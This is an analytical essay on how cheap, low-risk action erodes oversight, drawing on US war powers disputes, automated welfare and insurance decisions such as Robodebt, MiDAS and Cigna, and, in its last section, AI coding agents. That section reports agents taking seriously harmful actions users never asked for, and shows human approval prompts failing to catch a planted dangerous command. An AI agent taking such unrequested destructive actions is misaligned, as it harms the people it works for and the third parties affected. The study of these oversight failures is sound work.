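Danger to Americans doesn't guarantee that legal limits will hold, either. In December 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote a memorandum on whether the Constitution required Congress to approve a plan to seize Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. The office considers expected casualties, ground troops and the risk of escalation when it decides such questions. The plan involved ground forces and more than 150 aircraft, with as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route, according to Just Security's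 *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. The lawyers admitted that ground troops were the kind of force most likely to need approval. But they thought that even losing the entire strike force would probably not make the operation a war in the constitutional sense, and cited 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam for comparison. A test based on danger to troops restrains a president only if the lawyers applying it set the threshold low enough for an operation to reach.

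### The numbing effect and the light footprint

Druck argues that technology removes the pressures that once made Congress enforce limits on war. Drafts, rationing and long casualty lists give people a reason to protest. Members of Congress follow public opinion on war, so protest gives them a reason to confront the president. Druck's examples include the New York draft riots of 1863, the public reluctance that kept the United States out of the First World War for more than two years, and the movement against the Vietnam War. When machines do the fighting, the public grows numb to it, and the "triggers" for enforcing the Resolution disappear.

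Some of Druck's own history suggests that the size of an operation matters more than its technology. President Reagan sent 800 troops to Lebanon in 1982 without reporting it to Congress, and about 1,900 to Grenada in 1983, apparently without the consultation the law requires. President Clinton sent more than 20,000 to Haiti in 1994 without congressional approval. These operations put American soldiers on the ground, yet by Druck's account presidents faced few repercussions. Druck acknowledges that nearly all the legally doubtful operations were small, and that presidents have generally complied with the law when they sent larger forces. Small troop deployments, like drone strikes, may escape scrutiny because few Americans expect to be affected.

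Casualties can also take years to turn the public against a war, so an overseer who waits for heavy losses will act very late. In polls cited by Druck, support for withdrawal from Vietnam rose from 13 per cent in 1964 to 73 per cent in 1972, by which time the United States had suffered tens of thousands of casualties.

Druck doubts that the financial cost of war could alert the public instead. Commentators discussed the cost of the Libyan campaign, but the expense was too remote from most people's lives to make them protest. Druck also considers the reply that nobody need worry about wars fought only by machines, since the public would take notice if one grew into something worse. But the public would take notice only after the country was already in that war.

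Goldsmith and Waxman extend the argument from drones to what they call light-footprint warfare, which also includes cyberattacks and special operations raids. They think the public and Congress scrutinise these methods less because they are largely secret, conducted from a distance and pose little threat to American personnel. They also recognised in 2016 that Obama's reasoning about Libya would be available to every later president who wanted a long air campaign with few American casualties. The defence of the boat strikes nine years later confirmed this and went further than the Libya precedent.

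Goldsmith and Waxman's category doesn't isolate the effect of risk. It includes the raid that killed bin Laden, which was dangerous for the people who carried it out, and cyberattacks, which are usually secret as well as safe. They also offer a more reassuring explanation for the lack of scrutiny, that neither Congress nor the public objected to what Obama was doing. When he threatened to bomb Syria in 2013 and the public seemed opposed, he backed down. They still lean towards the more pessimistic view, because debate catches errors as well as excesses, and members of Congress are more likely to keep supporting a strategy when something goes wrong if they have openly approved it.

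Neither work compares how closely Congress examined light and heavy operations. Since September 2025, the same Congress has faced one operation of each kind.

### The boat strikes in Congress

The boat strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). If 65 of those people had died by 2 November 2025, about 184, or nearly three in four, died after the 60-day limit would have ended the campaign.

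Congress began to scrutinize the boat strikes early, without American deaths to prompt it. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, in September and again in October 2025. They asked for the orders behind the strikes, any written legal opinions, and a list of the cartels with which the United States was supposedly in conflict. By the end of October they had received none of these documents, the Washington Examiner reported, and they published their letters. The Senate also rejected two resolutions in 2025 that would have restricted the boat strikes or military action against Venezuela.

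The first attack drew the most intense scrutiny. Two people survived the initial strike on 2 September 2025, and a second strike killed them. In November The Washington Post published claims by unnamed sources that Hegseth had given a spoken order to leave no survivors. The Pentagon called the claims completely false. On 4 December Admiral Frank Bradley, who had directed the attack, told lawmakers in closed briefings that there had been no such order. At least one lawmaker who saw the video believed the survivors had been signalling for help, rescue or surrender.

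This was fire-alarm oversight, set off by a newspaper report of possible wrongdoing rather than by a loss to the United States. The Post also reported that the military had changed its procedures after the attack to provide for rescuing survivors. American forces rescued two people after a strike in October and sent them home. But the inquiry dealt mainly with how the military had treated two men in the water. As with Obama's drone strikes, attention to one attack did little to settle whether the campaign should continue.

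On 2 September 2026, a year after the first strike, the senior Democrats on four House committees introduced a resolution to end the campaign. *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) gives a toll of at least 227 dead and accuses the administration of failing to inform Congress properly about its use of lethal force. The strikes continued, and one on 30 November killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

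### The Iran war in Congress

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By early May, 13 American service members were dead and hundreds injured, and the war had cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, according to Just Security. The administration could not credibly argue that American forces faced no risk, so it needed a different argument when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired.

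On 1 May President Trump told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated". He wrote that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. His argument again relied on the idea from 1975 that hostilities require an exchange of fire. Just Security disputes both the definition and the facts. American ships were still blockading Iran's ports. On 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which marines then seized. On 4 May American forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted more than ten Iranian attacks on American forces since the ceasefire.

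Earlier presidents had stopped and restarted the clock too. Reagan treated clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report. Biden did much the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria in 2023 and 2024. The 60-day limit therefore failed both in the war that endangered troops and in the campaign that posed little risk to them, though for different reasons.

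Members of Congress responded with repeated votes on resolutions to end the war. The table gives the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Senate | 47 for | Rejected |
| Early June | House | Majority for | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Passed |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Passed |
| 15 September | House | Majority for | Passed |
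| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected |
| 19 November | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected |

On 23 June the Senate passed the resolution that the House had approved earlier that month. It was the first time both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities under the 1973 law, according to Zengerle (2026), *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. Four Republicans voted for it: Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul. The White House said the vote had "no significance" and attributed the result to Republican absences, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

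The White House was probably right about the absences. Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote. If both had opposed the resolution, the Senate would have split 50–50, and a tied vote fails.

The resolution also had doubtful legal force because it was a concurrent resolution, the type that *Chadha* seems to have made ineffective. The White House added that there were no hostilities to withdraw from because of the ceasefire. Scott Anderson, a legal expert at the Brookings Institution, told Zengerle that the executive branch would probably ignore the vote and that it wasn't clear who could sue to enforce it.

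Fighting resumed in July. On 23 July the House passed another resolution, with four Republicans in favour (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*). The House passed one more in September, but the Senate no longer agreed. A resolution fell one vote short there on 24 September, when Thom Tillis, a Republican who was not seeking re-election, supported ending the war for the first time (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*). By the vote on 19 November, only three Republicans remained in favour. Before that vote, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the president had never complied with the June resolution and said that dozens of American troops had died (Project Euthyna, 2026, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*).

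These totals depend partly on attendance. One Democrat missed the September vote and another missed the November vote. If both would have voted with most of their party, the resolutions had the support of 47 senators in March, 50 in June, 50 in September and 49 in November. Support rose by about three votes as the war's early losses mounted, then stopped rising even though the American death toll grew from 13 to dozens.

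The war's cost gave its opponents a more practical source of power. In June the administration was expected to ask Congress for tens of billions of dollars for the war. Just Security points out that such a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 opponents could block it. They wouldn't have to overcome a veto or persuade a court that the fighting counted as hostilities. Opponents would have no such bill to block if a campaign were cheap enough to fit within the existing military budget.

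### What else differed between the campaigns

Congress voted more often against the war that killed Americans, and both chambers passed a resolution to end it. We would expect this if danger to a country's own side prompts oversight. But the two campaigns differed in many other ways, some of which could explain the votes just as well.

The most obvious difference is scale. The war killed thousands of people in Iran and spread to several other countries, while the boat strikes killed an average of about three people per vessel destroyed. A regional war would probably have led to more votes than a series of attacks on small boats even if no American had died in it.

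The war also affected people who had no connection with the armed forces. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on the day of the June vote, only one in four Americans thought the war had been worth its costs. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that Kaine blamed the war for higher prices for food, fuel and other goods. This is some evidence against Druck's view that financial costs are too remote to rouse the public, at least when people pay them in shops and petrol stations. Removing soldiers also wouldn't remove every signal to the public, since a war fought entirely with drones could still disrupt oil shipments and anger voters.

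Elections may have made members more responsive, since the June vote came less than five months before the midterms, but elections don't explain the whole pattern. Republicans suffered sweeping defeats on 3 November, which The Jerusalem Post attributes largely to frustration with the war. Sixteen days later, the resolution to end the war received less support in the Senate than it had in June or September.

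The people under attack were different too. The administration described the boats' crews as terrorists bringing drugs to the United States, and two months into the campaign it had not released the names of the dead. Even the Democrats who introduced the resolution in September 2026 stressed that they agreed drugs were dangerous. Many voters may have felt little sympathy for suspected smugglers, regardless of the risk to U.S. forces. Congress would surely have reacted differently if the United States had killed 249 tourists from the same distance.

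An expired deadline is a weaker explanation, because both campaigns passed the 60-day mark without authorization. The deadline may still have helped opponents of the Iran war, because Trump had conceded in writing that hostilities began on 28 February. Members only had to argue that those hostilities hadn't ended, whereas opponents of the boat strikes had to argue that there had been hostilities at all.

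Party loyalty accounts for most of the votes. Nearly all Democratic senators supported ending the Iran war each time and nearly all Republicans opposed it, so the war's losses and rising prices could have changed only a few senators' minds. An earlier resolution on Venezuela had come just as close to passing. It failed only when Vice President JD Vance broke a tie, DeCamp notes. The intervention in Venezuela was far smaller and less costly than the war with Iran, but it did involve ground troops, so it is not an example of riskless force. It still shows that opposition could reach that level without months of losses and rising prices.

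Timing also complicates the comparison. The Senate voted on the boat strikes in 2025, when Republicans almost never opposed the president. By June 2026 some of them had also resisted him on domestic spending. A vote on the House resolution of September 2026 would avoid this problem, because the same members voted on Iran that month. If roughly as many of them supported ending the boat strikes as ending the war, American deaths and high fuel prices would seem to have made little difference to their votes. If far fewer did, the deaths and fuel prices might be the reason, but so might the scale of the war or the members' opinion of drug smugglers.

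## Automated decisions in public administration and insurance

A government that goes to war can lose soldiers, but a welfare office puts none of its staff in danger when it pursues a debt. The work does take staff time, which limits how many people the office can pursue, and it gives an employee the chance to object. Software that does the checking saves most of that time.

The best-documented example is Robodebt, which ran in Australia from 2015 to 2019. A royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence), an anti-corruption body and the Federal Court have since examined it.

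### What the officers checked

Centrelink, the welfare programme of Australia's Department of Human Services, paid people according to what they earned each fortnight. The department compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), by Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes this process. The comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, which staff ranked by risk. They investigated roughly the top 20,000 because they lacked the resources to investigate the rest.

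A discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean that a recipient owes money. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an officer would read the file and contact the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department might demand money only after that.

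The cost of officers' time therefore limited the number of cases and led the department to choose the strongest. The royal commission thought these 20,000 reviews had probably recovered most of the money overpaid each year. Staff had considered the remaining 280,000 or so cases the least worth checking. In 2015 the department proposed to pursue them too, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the welfare package that included the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years (Robodebt figures here are in Australian dollars).

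### How averaging created debts

Robodebt's software took the pay an employer had reported for a period, often a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. The department wrote to recipients, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure. If a recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the total without breaking it down, the department used the averages to calculate a debt and often added a 10 per cent penalty.

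Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the software averages to $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total. The penalty raises the demand to $2,860, although the person owes nothing.

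Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay is the same every fortnight. In 2014, pay varied between pay periods for about 53 per cent of Australia's casual workers, according to official figures cited in The Conversation. Before Robodebt, officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched what they earned.

### Who did the checking instead

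Recipients now had to do the work that officers had done, but without the legal power to demand records from employers. Some debts went back five years or more, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The royal commission found that the compliance team's telephone number had been deliberately left off the first letters to push people online. The department's budget didn't include the hours recipients spent searching for old payslips, so it greatly understated the work that checking required.

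The department also treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

Glenn's case studies give an idea of how much difference an officer's attention made. Centrelink told five people that they owed a total of $16,211, which fell to $1,210 after reassessment. One of them, a casual security guard whose former employer had closed, had confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, not knowing that the software would average it. His debt fell from $3,777 to zero. These people had complained to the Ombudsman, so their cases are probably worse than most.

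From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, having previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year. That comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because a notice only begins a case. Glenn compares the number of interventions, with about 783,000 planned for 2016–17, 39 times as many as before.

Starting in July 2015, a year before the online system began, staff applied the faulty rule by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Having a person on each case didn't stop the scheme, since the department had told staff to rely on the tax office's figure.

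### Who had warnings

The table lists the main warnings about averaging and how the government responded to them.

| Date | Source of the warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations | Ministers defended the scheme |
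| From 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions | The department corrected individual debts and kept averaging |
| 2017 | A Senate committee | Ministers cited the Ombudsman's more favourable report |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | The government never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The government abandoned debts that relied only on averaging two months later |

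People noticed the harm from Robodebt early, so it doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument that easy, risk-free action weakens oversight, in which harm goes unnoticed. Newspapers ran many stories about false debts within months of the full launch. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to the Senate inquiry mentions whistleblowers as well as recipients who approached the media. The Ombudsman opened an investigation without waiting for a request from Parliament. Yet the scheme continued for almost three years after the first wave of publicity.

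Deception is part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Officials can also mislead an overseer about an expensive programme, so we can learn little from this deception about how saving staff time affects oversight.

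The Ombudsman also had evidence that could have led to a different conclusion. Glenn asked whether the department had estimated how many debts were too high, and learned that it hadn't. Glenn still found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. About 20 per cent of the people it contacted turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the manual system, and Glenn found this reassuring. But that figure counted only people who had managed to explain the discrepancy. Someone who never received the letter could end up with a false debt and still count among the other 80 per cent. The proportion could therefore have stayed the same while the number of mistakes rose.

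In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying out the earlier recommendations. The royal commission found that the department had dissuaded the Ombudsman's office from discussing whether averaging was legal.

The tribunal came closest to the real problem when several of its members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt by itself. The department disagreed but didn't appeal. It looked for other evidence in those cases and kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that someone with the same complaint had won. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the important decisions.

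The department also lost little money by conceding a case. A typical debt was worth a few thousand dollars, while a ruling against averaging would have threatened more than a billion dollars of expected savings. The department could drop any debt that someone contested effectively and still collect from the people who hadn't contested theirs.

### What stopped Robodebt, and the compensation so far

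Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department responded to Masterton's case by recalculating her debt to nil, hoping to end the case. But the government's lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General for an opinion, which went against averaging. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income information could not establish her debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income information alone. Recipients began a class action the same day.

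In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and a 2021 settlement added $112 million.

In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people had registered to claim it, according to The New Daily (2026). The paper puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Most of those who repaid money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any further loss. These payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want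 an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported and flagged differences, and for almost two years the agency let it decide fraud cases without employee involvement. Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire, which the agency often sent to an online account they no longer checked. The agency treated a missing answer as a sign of fraud and could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. MiDAS also spread the quarterly income figures from employers evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

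The agency later reviewed 62,784 of its fraud findings. Robert Charette reports the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018):

| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Wrong findings of fraud | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

This evidence is unusually useful because the same agency handled both groups under the same law. The error rate was about half as high when an employee took part, but the agency didn't assign cases at random, so the employees may have had clearer ones. Even with staff involved, the process wrongly accused people of fraud in 44 per cent of cases, so their involvement evidently didn't mean that anyone had examined the evidence properly.

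The agency stopped leaving fraud decisions to the software in 2015, after claimants sued in federal court. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna kept doctors in its process for denying claims but used very little of their time. Its software, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

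At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken doctors 25,000 hours, and Cigna would have had to hire more of them or question fewer claims. Cigna replied that the system dealt with routine, inexpensive procedures and that patients had already received the care, but those patients could still be billed for it.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) explains why a person with the power to reject a proposal may seldom use it. After a Ming dynasty emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, the court's secretaries read the incoming documents and attached a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of red ink, but writing a different answer meant working through the matter from the beginning, so the secretaries' drafts usually became the decisions. Niu uses the term "verification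 gap" for the difficulty of checking what an intermediary has prepared.

Cigna's doctors were in much the same position. They had the authority to overrule the software, but to do so they would have had to open the patient's records. A rule that only requires a doctor's approval doesn't make a denial take as much work as it once did, because the doctor can approve it with a click.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

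Dutch officials spent a lot of time on the families they harmed. The tax authority accused thousands of parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. If parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, when the usual estimate was that it had affected about 26,000 parents.

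From 2013 the authority used a software model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications without being told what had raised their scores. Niu argues that the label created a presumption of guilt that caseworkers found almost impossible to overcome.

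Software was only partly to blame for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In one of the first cases to become public, a team of fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency, selected its customers themselves and stopped their benefits. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017. Until 2019, judges accepted the practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit. A strict rule and a determined anti-fraud team could have ruined many of these families without any risk score.

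The Dutch case is therefore evidence that staff time is not a safeguard in itself. The authority paid for the investigators' hours, but the investigators spent them trying to find fraud rather than testing whether the accusations were true. Officers who start from suspicion and work under an unforgiving rule can do a great deal of damage without automation.

### Payments cancelled by computer, 2022–2026

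Australia has since had another dispute over automated welfare decisions. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers can lose their payments if they miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over some cancellations, so they had to consider a person's circumstances first. But the software kept cancelling payments automatically. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that this had unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people before the government paused the process in July 2024.

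Whereas the department in Robodebt had removed an officer's inquiry to save money, the departments in this case hadn't provided the officer's judgement that Parliament had asked for. The Ombudsman did much better than it had over Robodebt, publicly calling the decisions unlawful. But the cancellations had gone on for more than two years, and there were few enough people for officers to have considered each case personally.

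The dispute then widened to other penalties under the framework. The government resumed some of the cancellations on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre counted more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause, and objected that officials had left important questions unanswered (*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026). It also claims that payments can again stop without human oversight (*Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, 2026). Cedar News reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful suspensions (*50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions*, 2026). These totals cover different kinds of decision from the Ombudsman's 964, so they don't mean that the earlier finding was too low.

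### Why so few people complained

From November 2016 to March 2017, Robodebt's online system affected at least 200,000 people. The Ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about these debts in those five months, or about one for every 600 people affected. That figure leaves out the many people who complained to Centrelink, a politician or a journalist. But an overseer that relied on the complaints it received would have missed nearly everyone affected.

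Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and few recipients knew that the law required income to be assessed separately for each fortnight. Someone with an irregular job and a five-year-old debt might reasonably assume that the government's figures were more reliable than their own memory. Some recipients paid money they didn't owe. Challenging a debt took time and confidence, and was hardest for people who were ill, in crisis or without internet access.

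The people affected were also scattered. Someone who opened a Robodebt letter at home couldn't tell whether it was an isolated mistake, whereas workers harmed by a factory closure know one another. Cigna's denials typically involved bills of a few hundred dollars, which many patients would rather pay than dispute. When Cigna considered adding another test to its system, it expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, according to ProPublica. At that rate, 285,000 of every 300,000 denials would go unchallenged.

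The legal scholar Danielle Citron described much of this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), years before Robodebt. American law normally requires an agency to consult the public when it makes a general rule, and to give a person notice and a hearing when it decides an individual case. Citron argues that software combines the two activities. A programmer who misstates a rule in code has in effect made a new one without consultation, and the software applies it to people who receive too little information to challenge it. In one of Citron's examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

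Citron also explains why the way American courts usually decide how much procedural protection to give people works badly for automated decisions. Courts weigh what one person stands to lose and the risk of a mistake against the cost to the government of further procedures. Hiring an expert to inspect a program looks too expensive when the dispute is about one family's benefits, but a faulty rule affects everyone the program applies it to. For example, a $1 million inspection of Robodebt would have cost far more than a single debt of $2,600, but only about $2.30 for each of the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts.

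Other voters may not press for such an inspection while a system appears to work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report a UK survey experiment on the use of AI in taxation, welfare and bail decisions. When descriptions emphasised efficiency, people trusted the government more but felt that citizens had less control. When descriptions emphasised that the decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to short descriptions, not political action, but it suggests that public approval depends heavily on whether people have been told about the problems.

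### Would officials have done better?

Human officials also approve decisions without reading them. The Dutch investigators, the Australian staff who used averages by hand and the Michigan employees who were wrong in 44 per cent of cases all give reason not to idealise manual work. A fair comparison is between the automated system and the officers an agency actually had, including the tired and careless ones.

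But even careless officers have to be paid, and they can object. Whistleblowers helped bring Robodebt to the newspapers, partly because the scheme still needed employees. The online system worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to handle enquiries. There might have been fewer witnesses if the scheme had needed nobody to answer the telephones.

Software has the advantage of leaving records. The Australian government could identify and refund the debts that relied on income averaging, and Michigan could review 62,784 fraud findings. ProPublica could report that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case because Cigna had recorded their times. Nobody would have timed a clerk doing the same work on paper. When people decide cases by hand, similar mistakes may never be discovered.

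These records proved the errors only after someone had a reason to look and the power to obtain them. Computer records could show how the department had calculated each debt, but the evidence of what officials knew was in emails, briefings and legal advice. Beach notes that the royal commission published many thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers hadn't had when they accepted the 2021 settlement. Those documents supported the new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, which led to the much larger settlement in 2026.

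Niu offers some evidence that digital administration can make failures harder for outsiders to see, even though it keeps records. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu attributes this to capable administrations dealing with failures internally before the public hears of them. But capable administrations may also make fewer mistakes, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

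An audit of randomly chosen decisions could show how often they are wrong. In April 2017, Glenn suggested auditing a sizeable sample of Robodebt decisions this way, including some about people who had never answered the first letter. The government continued to use income averaging for another two and a half years.

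## AI agents whose actions seem to cost nothing

Robodebt needed a proposal to Cabinet, a budget and a department to run it. An employee can now start an AI agent by typing a paragraph, go home, and find in the morning that it has taken thousands of actions. These actions seem costless because the person who starts the agent pays very little for each one. Other burdens fall on third parties, on the people who review the work, or on whoever suffers a rare but large failure, and these people often have no say in how much the agent does.

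### What one night's work costs

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to tidy the product catalogue overnight and email suppliers about missing details. The agent takes 5,000 actions. It reads and edits files, runs tests, sends 40 emails, and leaves 60 changes for a colleague to check. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who pays | What for | Cost for the night |
|---|---|---|
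| The engineer's budget | 5,000 actions at one cent each | $50 |
| The suppliers | 40 emails, 15 minutes each, at $40 an hour | $400 |
| The colleague's team | 60 changes, 10 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $600 |
| The company and its customers | A 1-in-500 chance of a failure costing $200,000 | $400 on average |

The engineer's budget covers $50 of an average total of $1,450, or about 3 per cent. Few companies require a manager's agreement to spend $50, but a manager would have to agree to someone spending two weeks on the catalogue, because a person taking the same 5,000 steps at a minute each would need 83 hours.

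The large failure is the easiest loss to overlook, because it doesn't happen on 499 nights out of 500. An engineer who runs the agent on 250 nights a year has about a 61 per cent chance of having no such failure that year, and might reasonably tell colleagues that the agent is safe. The suppliers are unlikely to complain about losing fifteen minutes, but the colleague who loses ten hours probably will. Review time can therefore still be an attention trigger, at least until the company automates the reviewing too.

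The emails also matter because nobody can unsend them. They make up 0.8 per cent of the night's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the same share of irreversible actions in a sample of nearly a million taken by agents using the Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had Claude classify the actions. Even at 0.8 per cent, an agent this busy takes 40 irreversible actions a night.

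### Prompts that people seldom refuse

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. People stop paying close attention to such prompts after a while, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

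The approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful person would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a request they should refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

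Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, a program that reads each action the agent is about to take and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
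| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated check would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. The testers could refuse but seldom did, like the Cigna doctors who signed denials in about a second.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the agent and gains when people let it run for longer. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse as a session went on, since the stakes didn't change between the fifth prompt and the sixtieth. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they can reach fifty prompts quickly.

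Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves and 2.4 per cent of those that used the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and because users had chosen between the two methods, other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team subscribers.

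### Less oversight, or better-aimed oversight?

People who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent in some other way. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by the time they have used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for people who have used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong, and argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action.

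The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for that conclusion. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, and anyone who distrusted it may have stopped long before then.

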